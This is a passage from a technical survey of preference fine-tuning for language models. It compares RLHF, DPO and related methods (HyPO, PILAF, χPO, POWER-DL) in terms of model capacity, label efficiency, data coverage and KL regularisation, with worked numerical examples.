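This is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a partition function for the rest of the answer. The prompt's partition function cancels in DPO's loss, but the policy still in effect has to learn one for every partial answer. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, so either model could be the weaker one.

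Small experiments with GPT-2 Large are consistent with the theory. When Shi and colleagues limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. They also attribute DPO's early win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments to a limited reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs.

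### Sparse rewards and small datasets

RLHF may also need fewer labels than DPO when both models can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. This could happen if a few qualities decide which answer people like. With $n$ labels, a reward model restricted to $k$ features has a squared error of about $k\log d/n$ on the reward differences in the dataset, while DPO's error is about $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, the errors are $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many labels to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

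DPO can't use the sparsity because the policy's choice of first token must also reflect what the reference model would write next. This mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour, and the result depends on all the features.

Finding the best $k$ features is computationally hard, and the guarantee for a practical method is much weaker, at about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$. With that many labels, the practical method's bound is larger than DPO's error, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for the method that finds the best $k$ features. In the GPT-2 tests, though, which used 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, especially with fewer comparisons.

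### The data each design can use

| What the loss matches | Data it accepts | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy distribution | scored samples from the current policy (reverse KL) or from any distribution with known probabilities (forward KL) | importance weights and an estimate of $Z$ for the forward KL |
| Reward values | single scored completions from any source | a value of $\beta\log Z$ for every prompt |
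| Reward differences | two or more scored completions to the same prompt, from any source | scores whose differences have a consistent scale |
| Preferences | labelled pairs from any source | labels that sometimes disagree, or another limit on the margin |

EXO, which matches shares of probability within a small group of replies, can also use labelled pairs or scored groups from the reference policy. Only the design that matches reward values can use a user's thumbs-up on a single reply, unless a developer first trains a reward model on such ratings. A loss that accepts data from any source may not learn equally well from every source.

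### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to explain why RLHF might beat offline pairwise losses. Their pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every completion and every policy that training could produce}$$

They prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if this condition holds. RLHF needs the condition only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

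RLHF and DPO penalise distance from the reference policy differently. RLHF measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so a policy that starts writing unusual text incurs a penalty. DPO uses only the completions in the dataset, so comparing only C and A allowed a policy with probabilities of 0.05 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.09 for C. This policy's KL divergence from the reference would be about 11.5 if the reference wrote B once in a million answers, and infinite if the reference never wrote B.

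RLHF's condition is weaker but still hard to satisfy. A policy can give 1% of its probability to an answer that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the reference policy and still have a KL divergence from the reference below 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that such extreme ratios don't occur.

Their hybrid method, HyPO, trains on labelled pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on new samples from the policy. The new samples need no labels or reward model, but generating them takes time. If judges compare C and A many times and the penalty has a very small weight, HyPO's solution in the example is 0.23 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.41 for C. This is close to the target, but as with PRO-P, B would keep this probability even if it were a terrible answer. HyPO beat DPO in win rate and KL divergence on summaries of Reddit posts, and it also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

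Song and colleagues also argue that likelihood displacement can be useful. If a dataset contains only mediocre answers, a model that generalises well may move probability from all of them to better ones it has never seen.

### On-policy pairs

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) argues that sampling from the current policy and using a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers have separate benefits, and recommends combining them. Later experiments by Sun and colleagues support this, since online training clearly beat offline training when the true rewards were available.

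Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason. When pairs are sampled from the current policy, the squared reward-difference loss follows the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, as the pointwise loss does, even if the policy can't represent the target. The restricted policy in the example always keeps A and C in the same proportion, so reference pairs and on-policy pairs contain the same mixture of comparisons with B, which is why matching reward differences gave the same solution as minimising the reverse KL.

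The match is only approximate for DPO, because the logistic function flattens large differences. A sampler called PILAF compensates by choosing pairs with large implicit reward differences more often. A pair with a difference of 4 needs about 14 times the weight of a tied pair. The approximation works well only if the policy's implicit reward differences are already close to the true ones, and a limited policy may never get that close. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can then remain worse than RLHF, even with PILAF's on-policy sampling. But online DPO can beat RLHF when the reward model has the same limits as the policy, because online DPO learns from comparisons of the policy's current answers.

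### Which pairs to label

Generating answers is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many answers per prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. The method chooses all the pairs before labelling starts, because annotation usually happens in batches.

The more predictable a label is, the less information it provides. If $p$ is the probability that one answer wins, the information about the margin is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a tie, 0.149 for C against A, and 0.007 for a reward difference of 5. A label's usefulness also depends on how much an error in that margin would reduce the final policy's score. The paper combines both effects in one information matrix and proves matching upper and lower bounds on DPO's expected shortfall from the optimum.

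In the running example, a fully flexible policy trained on many labels falls about $1.7/n$ short of the optimum on average if the three pairs are labelled equally often. If the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, the shortfall is about $1.9/n$, so reaching the same average performance takes roughly 14% more labels. The target policy's most common answer, C, appears in only about half of the pairs sampled from the reference policy, compared with two-thirds under equal labelling.

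The paper reports that its designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules on film reviews and on the dialogue dataset HH. But the best choice of pairs depends on the rewards, which are unknown before labelling. The theory also assumes that the policy can represent the target. If it can't, changing which pairs judges compare changes the policy DPO learns, and choosing informative pairs could make that policy worse. In the restricted example, labelling every pair with equal frequency gives a lower objective than using pairs sampled from the reference policy.

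### A stronger penalty for poor coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak when data are limited. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference policy writes once in a million times. Its KL divergence is only about 1.06. They measure coverage by

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

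which is about 10,000 for this policy. This number matters because the learned reward is least reliable on rare answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error on the policy's answers is at most $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}}$ times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers. A penalty on $\chi^2$ therefore limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the reward.

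Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's margin with $\phi(z)=z+\log z$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\!\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

The clip keeps the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is an upper bound on the rewards. The constant for each prompt still cancels. If $\beta=1$, the rejected answer's probability stays the same, and the margin is 10, DPO would make the preferred answer about 22,000 times as likely, while χPO without the clip would make it 8.8 times as likely.

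This changes the target policy. In the running example at $\beta=1$, χPO's target policy assigns probabilities of 0.37 to A, 0.32 to B and 0.31 to C, so χPO needs a smaller $\beta$ to move as far as DPO. The Kimi loss also adds a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL penalty, but in that loss the rewards determine the $\chi^2$ penalty's strength.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of labels χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's own coverage. For methods without this guarantee, the number typically depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. They also show that adding a likelihood term on reference samples to DPO, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, does not provide this guarantee for general policies.

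χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the training answers, which is often false for public datasets. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, give examples with three answers where this assumption fails. In one, a poor answer appears in a single comparison and wins by luck, as an answer with a reward 1 point lower does 27% of the time. DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO (for $\beta$ up to 1/3) then all give it too much probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, each method ends more than 0.15 below the best available policy with a probability of at least about 10%, however many labels the dataset has. In another example, a good answer loses its only comparison, and training damages a reference policy that was already the best available.

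An alternative method, POWER-DL, drops the penalty for leaving the reference policy, uses a weighted entropy bonus, and guards against errors in the learned reward. It also adjusts the labels during training so that doubtful pairs gradually lose influence. It scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard.
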